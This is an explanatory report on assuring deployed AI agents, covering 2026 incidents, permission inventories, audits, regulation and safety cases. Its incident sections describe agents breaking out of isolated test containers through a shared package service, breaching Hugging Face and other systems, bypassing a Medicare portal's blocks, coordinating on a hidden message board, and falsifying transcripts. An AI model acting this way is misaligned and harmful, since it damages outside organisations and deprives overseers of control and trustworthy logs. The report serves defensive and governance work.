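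A less well-documented case involves a public website. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the agents wrote thousands of messages and used the site to keep coordinating. An inventory entry such as "can read public websites" would not show that agents can also write to a wiki that anyone can edit. Such a site is an outbound channel, and agents that are supposed to work separately can use it to leave notes for one another.

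### Isolation that did not hold

The most serious incident began in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, covers tests on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no permitted way to contact the others. For the software packages that agents sometimes need, OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that it ran internally. All the containers shared this service, which could itself reach the internet to fetch packages.

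The agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face using login details that other people had accidentally exposed and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one production machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 19 July other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

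Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both outside safety organisations, had six days at OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. There was so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and they did not check OpenAI's own report.

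The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion gained them nothing. A reviewer who wrote an inventory by asking which systems the task required would not have listed Hugging Face, and one who asked what a cheating agent might want probably would not have either.

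OpenAI had several earlier chances to correct its picture of what the agents could reach:

- On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It attacked the package service to try to reach the internet, and failed.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file.
- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and noticed forbidden internet access.
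- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They blocked that route, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

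Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. Part of the problem was that teams didn't share what they knew about the agents' reach. The people who handled the outage in July didn't understand what the message board meant, though another team had seen it in use in May.

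Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI-assisted monitoring system connected separate warning signs, and that the company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's systems started an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

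The last case involved another organisation's access controls. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines requested information from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files. These held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent's activity on three other government sites seems to have been normal.

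OpenAI had expected the agent to look up published figures, and the government had expected the portal to keep its other files closed. An inventory on OpenAI's side could have recorded web access correctly and still been wrong about what the agent could reach, because it couldn't show how well each website protects its files. The portal was a legacy system. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says that the agent was taking part in an internal test, and that OpenAI discovered the access in August during a review of past activity. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government's systems had failed to detect it. These accounts rest on ministers' remarks and a company statement, so they are much less detailed than the technical reports on the July attack.

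### What an inventory could have caught

The incidents divide roughly as follows.

| Incident | Kind of error | What a reviewer could have found beforehand | What depended on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | Open access | The test machines could reach the internet | Whether Claude would stop once a target looked real |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Open access, wider than its purpose | The connection had no limit on destinations | Whether an agent would deceive strangers to solve its task |
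| German wiki | Open access | Agents could write to public pages | Whether separate agents would start to coordinate there |
| OpenAI's July tests | Failed isolation | All the containers shared a service that could reach the internet | Whether agents could find unknown flaws in that service |
| Medicare portal | Failed isolation | The portal was old and held non-public files | Whether an agent would work around a refusal |

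An inventory works best for the first three. It can catch mistakes like Anthropic's if somebody checks each entry against the running system instead of copying it from the design. AISI's case needed a narrower entry and a date for reviewing it.

The July attack is harder to classify, because a better inventory would have caught the first half of it. OpenAI says the agents built their original message board with the credentials it had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Wijk and colleagues add that the later board, the main one used in the attack, required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Without judging how clever the agents were, anyone could have asked what the package service let an agent change and who else could see the change. They could then have discovered that the service connected agents meant to be separate.

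The second half did require an undiscovered flaw, which no list of permissions could have included. OpenAI learned of one route on 5 July and closed it, but within three days the agents had found another, so its revised picture of their reach was wrong. By then, the useful facts were that the models could discover new flaws in ordinary software and that they kept trying when a task was impossible. OpenAI later worked out that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. A security team that knew both facts about the models would have had good reason to treat the package service as a possible way out, even if it had no known flaws.

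For a model with such abilities, the inventory has to include indirect access. If an agent can reach a service and might take control of it, the agent can potentially reach everything the service can. OpenAI adopted this view after the attack. It removed the package service from the test environment, and it now uses technical controls to block its riskiest workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. The drawback of removing the service is that some tasks needed it.

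Applying the rule without limit would make almost any inventory useless. An invoice agent can reach a mail server, which can reach everybody, so the list would include the whole company. The deployer has to stop at a barrier it is willing to rely on, and its choice depends on how capable it thinks the model is. A firewall that was a sensible stopping point for a 2024 model may not be one for a model that finds new flaws in hardened software. So the sceptics are right that an inventory can't establish an agent's reach without some knowledge of the model. But most of the incidents also involved plain mistakes that no benchmark score would have revealed.

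OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. If two barriers each had a 10% chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. In the July tests the barriers were closely connected, because the same service supplied packages, carried messages and provided a route to the internet.

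### What the reduced safeguards imply

Most of these agents ran without the protections that customers get. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking so they could measure what the models could do. The model behind most of the July attack was also a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part. So the rates in these incidents don't apply to an ordinary office.

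AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI ran experiments after the attack and found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also tested a reviewing model that it offers to customers, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

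This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and the reduction came from its own harness and instructions. A firm that builds its own harness gets neither unless it copies them. A hundredfold reduction can also still leave a noticeable rate. If, for example, agents attacked outside systems in 5% of runs under test conditions, the reduced rate would be one run in 2,000, and a firm that ran 1,000 tasks a month would see an attack about every two months. An invoice agent's rate should be much lower, since nobody asks it to hack anything and most of its tasks are possible.

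The incidents suggest that an agent can go out of bounds even when its task doesn't involve hacking. The agent that attacked the package service on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that got around the Medicare portal's refusals was looking up public spending. The PocketOS agent was in ordinary commercial use when it deleted its company's database. All three had met an obstacle while doing the kind of work that offices give to agents. An invoice agent will meet a similar obstacle when a supplier's link has expired. A deployer can reasonably expect such behaviour to be rarer with the normal safeguards on, but should test for it by giving the agent tasks that it can't complete.

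When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it.

### The official responses

The US government responded first, in October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published key practices on incident readiness and response for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including rules for restarting agents after an incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* praises the document as the first joint government attempt to bring discipline to this kind of failure, but argues that it overlooks the organisations that agents break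 into. Its author co-founded Mitiga, a cloud security company, so he has a commercial interest in some of the measures he recommends.

He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably over 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing a highly capable agent at the time, so the document wasn't mainly written for them. It tells AI developers to notify those affected and to revoke credentials, but only credentials the developers control, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest.

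Notification can come too late to be useful. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox. The TechRadar article also reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australian investigators would have had six days to save the logs from the day of the access, and the three companies might have had nothing left to examine. Keeping logs for a year would have covered all these delays.

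Developers may also disagree about what they have to report. According to eSecurity Planet, OpenAI responded to the wiki story by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach. OpenAI promised to publish its own framework.

The article's other main criticism is that the US document recommends monitoring the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but leaves out identity logs, which record the accounts, tokens and permissions that an agent uses when it acts on other systems. The July attack supports this criticism, because the alert on 19 July that finally led OpenAI to its own agents came from unusual identity-related activity. Records that the agent produces are also less trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined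 to show a different command from the one that had run. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. A log kept by the receiving system would avoid this problem, as long as the agent can't alter it.

The complaint about overlooked victims is weaker, because the document states who its intended readers are and NIST plans to cover agentic systems in later work. For now, a company that neither trains nor tests advanced agents has to adapt advice written for companies that do.

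Australia's response is also about testing. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 12 November 2026, is for organisations that assess AI models' hacking abilities or prepare models for use in cyber defence. It focuses on riskier tests, in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or testers have reduced the safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's tests relied on a prompt that falsely told Claude it had no internet access, and Claude planned accordingly.

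The guidance excludes systems in everyday use, which the directorate's earlier advice on agents covers. But one of its recommendations would be useful to any deployer: organisations should model how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, not just list them. The firm with the invoice agent could do this for a service that turns scanned invoices into text. The inventory might record the service as a converter that changes nothing and sends nothing out. A reviewer who asked what would happen if the agent took control of the converter might find that it runs on the same server as the payroll system. The firm could then move the converter before connecting the agent.

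## Who can supply the knowledge, and what the record should contain

To judge whether the scanned-invoice converter gives the agent a way into payroll, a reviewer has to know whether the model could take over such a service and what else runs on the server. The developer is best placed to know about the model, and only the firm knows about the server.

Commercial products often split the knowledge among more parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot Breeze, which lets companies create agents by filling in templates. Breeze automatically picks the model, always one of OpenAI's. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with their agents, and the customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer therefore each hold part of the evidence about an agent.

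People disagree about who should supply the missing knowledge. Some want developers to disclose more, some want deployers to run their own tests, and others want to bring in outside auditors.

### What a developer can disclose

A developer can run tests that no customer can. It can switch off a model's safeguards, study how training changed the model's behaviour, and pay experts to attack it for weeks. One set of results can also serve thousands of customers, so repeating the work for each one would be wasteful.

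Developers publish many of these results in a *system card*, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. A firm that builds its invoice agent on GPT-6 Astra could use OpenAI's card for that model to see how much a confirmation policy and an explicit ban on internet access reduced misbehaviour in tests.

The firm can't work out its own error rate from the card. Even with the confirmation policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% in OpenAI's deliberately difficult tasks. At that rate, the firm's 1,000 invoices a month would lead to 43 unauthorised payments, which is probably a large overestimate. To correct it, the firm would need to know how often its clerks' requests are as confusing as OpenAI's, and only the firm can find that out.

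No card for a general model could cover the firm's own set-up either. OpenAI doesn't know that the payment system once released small drafts automatically, or that the agent's account might inherit access to payroll files. A developer also has a product to sell and chooses which of its results to publish.

### How much agent makers disclose

Many deployers buy a finished agent instead of building one, so they also depend on what its maker discloses. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, including 12 chat assistants with tools, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% had responded by publication.

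| What was missing | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 26 |
| Results of the maker's own safety tests | 25 |
| Any information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Any documented guardrails | 9 |
| A documented way to stop the agent | 4 |

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, which makes 240 entries across the whole sample. The team found no information for 135 of these (56%). The share was 44% for chat assistants and 66% for enterprise platforms, which companies connect to their customer records. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. It also had its own system card, as did ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

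Leon Staufer, the study's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agents built on it. But much of the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

The index is good evidence that a deployer can't rely on public documents, but weaker evidence about how much testing companies do. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some demonstrations but didn't test the agents. An empty field may mean only that the company keeps its results private, and an enterprise supplier might show them to a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement. The sample also favours well-known products, and some makers may have published more since 2025.

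A buyer can use the empty fields as a list of questions. HubSpot, for example, has disclosed that an outside company penetration-tested Breeze, but not the method or the results. A buyer could ask for the report and check whether the testers attacked an agent that had tools or only the website around it.

### What a deployer has to test

Even with full disclosure, the deployer would still have to run tests. After its long-horizon model got past a sandbox, OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when their tasks resemble those in real deployment, including in length. It also found that improving the model's results on tests built from its earlier failures led to safer behaviour in production. A firm deploying an invoice agent can build such tests from the real tasks in its mailbox and the failures in its payment records.

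A deployer usually gets the model with its safeguards on and can't examine its training. It can measure how often an agent misreads invoices, for example, but it can't establish the most damage the model could do to a server. Small firms may not have anyone who can write a convincing attack. Deployers may also have a conflict of interest, because the manager who wants the agent in service may be running the tests.

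### What outside auditors can add

An auditor has less reason to want a good result and could in principle see evidence from both sides, but the audited company decides much of what the auditor sees.

OpenAI's latest arrangement shows how this works. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

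- Apollo Research, which had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for its results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
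- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

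In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of that pledge. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

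These audits could make OpenAI's claims about its models more credible, which would help every deployer that relies on those claims. But the auditors won't look at a customer's payment system, so the firm would have to hire its own tester and pass on whatever the developer has disclosed.

Developers should supply the evidence about a model's upper limits and known failures, and deployers should test the finished system on their own work. Auditors are most useful for checking claims that either side has a reason to exaggerate. Deployers should keep the record, because they decide what access to grant and can switch the agent off.

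### A bill of materials for an agent

Anyone applying a test result to an agent first has to know which agent the result describes. A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a piece of software, with the supplier and version of each. When someone discloses a flaw in a component, an organisation that keeps these lists can look up which of its systems contain that component.

An ordinary list of code libraries would leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. The model belongs on the list, and so does any text that the model treats as guidance. For the invoice agent, part of the list might look like this:

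| Component | Version to record | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version, not a name that always points to the latest | The developer |
| Harness | Release 5.1 | The harness supplier |
| Standing instructions | Hash of the approved text | The firm's IT team |
| Payment tool | Version 3.2, with a hash of its description | The firm's IT team |
| Mail connector | Version 1.8, with a hash of its description | The mail supplier |
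| Template for reading invoices | Hash of the template | The author of an outside plugin |

The last column shows where a change could come from without the firm's knowledge. In this example, four of the six components belong to outsiders. *Pinning* a component means fixing it at the recorded version, so the agent doesn't use a new version until somebody approves it. If the plugin's author rewrites the template, its hash will no longer match, and the harness can refuse to load it.

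Such lists are more valuable because many agents share components. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools, and almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A flaw in one popular connector or model could affect many products at once.

The firm can't compute a hash for a model that runs on the developer's computers, so it has to trust the developer to keep the version fixed. On a platform that picks the model automatically, as Breeze does, the customer may only be able to record the model as "chosen by the supplier". Last month's test results are then less reliable, because the supplier may have switched models since. The list also doesn't show what the components can access, so the firm still needs its permission inventory.

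### What laws and standards require

Few binding rules would require a firm to record any of this for an invoice agent. The EU AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build AI systems on them documentation that helps those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

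The Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers will have to supply instructions that state what the system can do, where its performance is limited and how people should oversee it, and deployers will have to follow them. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that scores CVs would normally be covered, but one that matches invoices to orders probably wouldn't.

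Other binding rules concern much larger harms than a £500 payment to a thief. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the EU's rules for models with systemic risk and under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which deals with catastrophic risk.

| Rule or standard | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: documentation for companies that build on a model | Yes | In application since August 2025 |
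| EU AI Act: instructions for high-risk systems | Yes, once it applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, for developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Published |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | No | Proposed |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | No | Preliminary draft |

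ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on basic security for AI systems, would give deployers much of the information they need from a developer, including the system's intended scope, limitations, guardrails and potential failure modes.

NIST is still working on its guidance for agents. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes separate overlays for single agents and for several agents working together. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of technology. In October 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that assess credit, had an outline for readers to review, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project changed its name that month, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

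The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. NIST says it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. An initial public draft was to follow the comment period, which ended in January (Farmer and Abutouq, *Cybersecurity Insight*). NIST is reviewing comments, according to the project's page under its new name, *Cyber SI Profile*, which also lists three working sessions in April and May 2026.

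A firm that waits for final NIST guidance could therefore deploy its agent long before that guidance is published. It can instead use the drafts as checklists and start its own record now.

### The assurance record

An *assurance record* is the maintained document that states what is known about a deployed system, on what evidence, and what remains unknown. For the invoice agent at stage 3, when it pays known suppliers within its cap, the record might contain these entries:

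| Entry | What the firm writes | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices to orders and pay known suppliers; no new suppliers, refunds or contracts | The firm |
| Versions | The bill of materials | The firm and its suppliers |
| Abilities and limits | Matches one invoice to one order; mixes up amounts in threads with six of each; links to both sets of tests | The firm's tests and the system card |
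| Effective authority | Reads the accounts mailbox; pays up to £500 each and £2,000 in any 24 hours; everything else in the permission inventory | The firm |
| Failure modes | The failures in the test plan, with dates and results | The firm, starting from published lists |
| Safeguards | Account check, payment cap and recipient list, each with the date of its last test | The firm |
| Unknowns | How the agent responds to a skilled attacker; whether the model could take over the invoice converter | The firm, the developer and outside testers |
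| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy | The firm |
| Expiry | 31 March | The firm |
| Retest triggers | A new model, tool description, data source, memory setting or user group | The firm |

The purpose entry should include what the agent must not do. If the entry doesn't rule out renewing subscriptions, the owner could easily mistake an unrequested renewal for initiative.

The abilities entry should keep the developer's evidence separate from the firm's. The system card describes how the model performed in OpenAI's harness, while the firm's results describe how this agent performed on these invoices. A combined score would hide which of the two had gone out of date.

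Each unknown needs a limit on the harm it could cause and a person who will try to resolve it. For example, until a tester finds out whether the model could take over the invoice converter, the converter stays on a server with nothing valuable on it.

One entry under failure modes might read as follows, using the invented results from the firm's test plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A hostile email can't make the agent pay an account outside the supplier records |
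| Evidence | The payment system rejects other accounts. In 300 runs with 60 different emails, the agent made no such payment. The system blocked nine attempts |
| Doubt | The firm's own staff wrote the emails. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could first get a false account into the supplier records |
| Limit on the harm | £2,000 in any 24 hours |
| Next step | An outside tester tries to add a false supplier by 31 January |
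| Decision | The head of accounts payable accepts the risk until 31 March |

If the same email tends to produce the same result each time, the 300 runs amount to only 60 observations, so the failure rate could be as high as about 5% instead of 1%.

The nine blocked attempts also belong in the evidence, although no money moved. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in the newsletter thezvi, similarly argues that developers' incident reports should count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something prevents it.

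### From separate claims to a safety case

A record can contain many true claims and still leave it unclear whether the agent is safe enough. A *safety case* joins those claims into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

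Suppose the firm wants to show that an attack could cost it no more than £4,000 in payments. Its argument would need four claims:

1. The payment system stops the agent after £2,000 in any 24 hours.
2. The agent can't change that limit.
3. The agent has no other way to spend the firm's money.
4. Someone will notice the attack and stop the agent within two days.

If all four claims are true, the conclusion follows. Writing them down also shows what the firm has yet to prove. For example, it may have tested the cap thoroughly but never checked whether the agent can order something on account by email. If the agent can, the third claim is false.

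The firm can be less confident in the conclusion than in any single claim. If it is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and they are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all four hold (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). If they aren't independent, the figure could be from 80% to 95%. The first two claims both depend on the payment system, so one flaw there could make both false.

Most work on safety cases for AI concerns the companies that train the most advanced models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expressly excludes downstream developers who build products on those models. OpenAI's proposal applies even earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally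 the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a safety case would be written and reviewed. The training team writes the case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new finding, such as a flaw in a sandbox, could undermine the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

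According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines don't cover a model's use inside the company or by customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes somewhat further, saying that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to customers. Neither review could cover the invoice agent's payment system, so the firm has to supply that part of the argument itself.

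thezvi calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The worry is reasonable, because a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. It applies less to the firm's argument about money, which rests on a cap that holds whatever the agent tries, than to a claim that the agent will never mislead a clerk.

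### Whether the record becomes paperwork

An agent's record could go unopened between audits, as many security managers will have seen happen with a risk register. The index gives some reason to expect this. Half of the 30 agents came with a reference to a safety framework and most had compliance certificates, but only a few makers published test results. Staufer and colleagues warn of a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles and disclose the evidence selectively.

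The best way to keep the record current is to make its entries control what the system can do, so that an out-of-date record stops work. When the record expires on 31 March, the agent's payment credential should expire too, so that the owner has to renew both. When a component's hash no longer matches the one in the bill of materials, the harness should not load that component. OpenAI's guidelines apply the same idea to training, where a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

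The firm can also check the record against the running system. If ten of 100 factual entries were wrong, a reviewer who checked ten at random would have a 67% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 30 would raise that to 98%. The reviewer should test each entry directly, for example by trying to send a payment of £501, because the owner would only repeat the same belief.

OpenAI's practice of written dissent would also work in a small firm. A colleague from another department could spend an afternoon writing the strongest argument against letting the agent make payments, and the owner would have to reply in the record. If the owner always replies that the supplier has a certificate, the firm will know it has no evidence of its own.

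A full record takes time to compile, and some agents don't justify the work. An assistant that summarises public web pages and can't send anything needs perhaps half a page, listing its owner, its version and a test of what it can reach. The invoice agent needs a much fuller record before it can pay anyone. A firm that can't keep that record up to date should let the agent only draft payments and have a clerk release each one.
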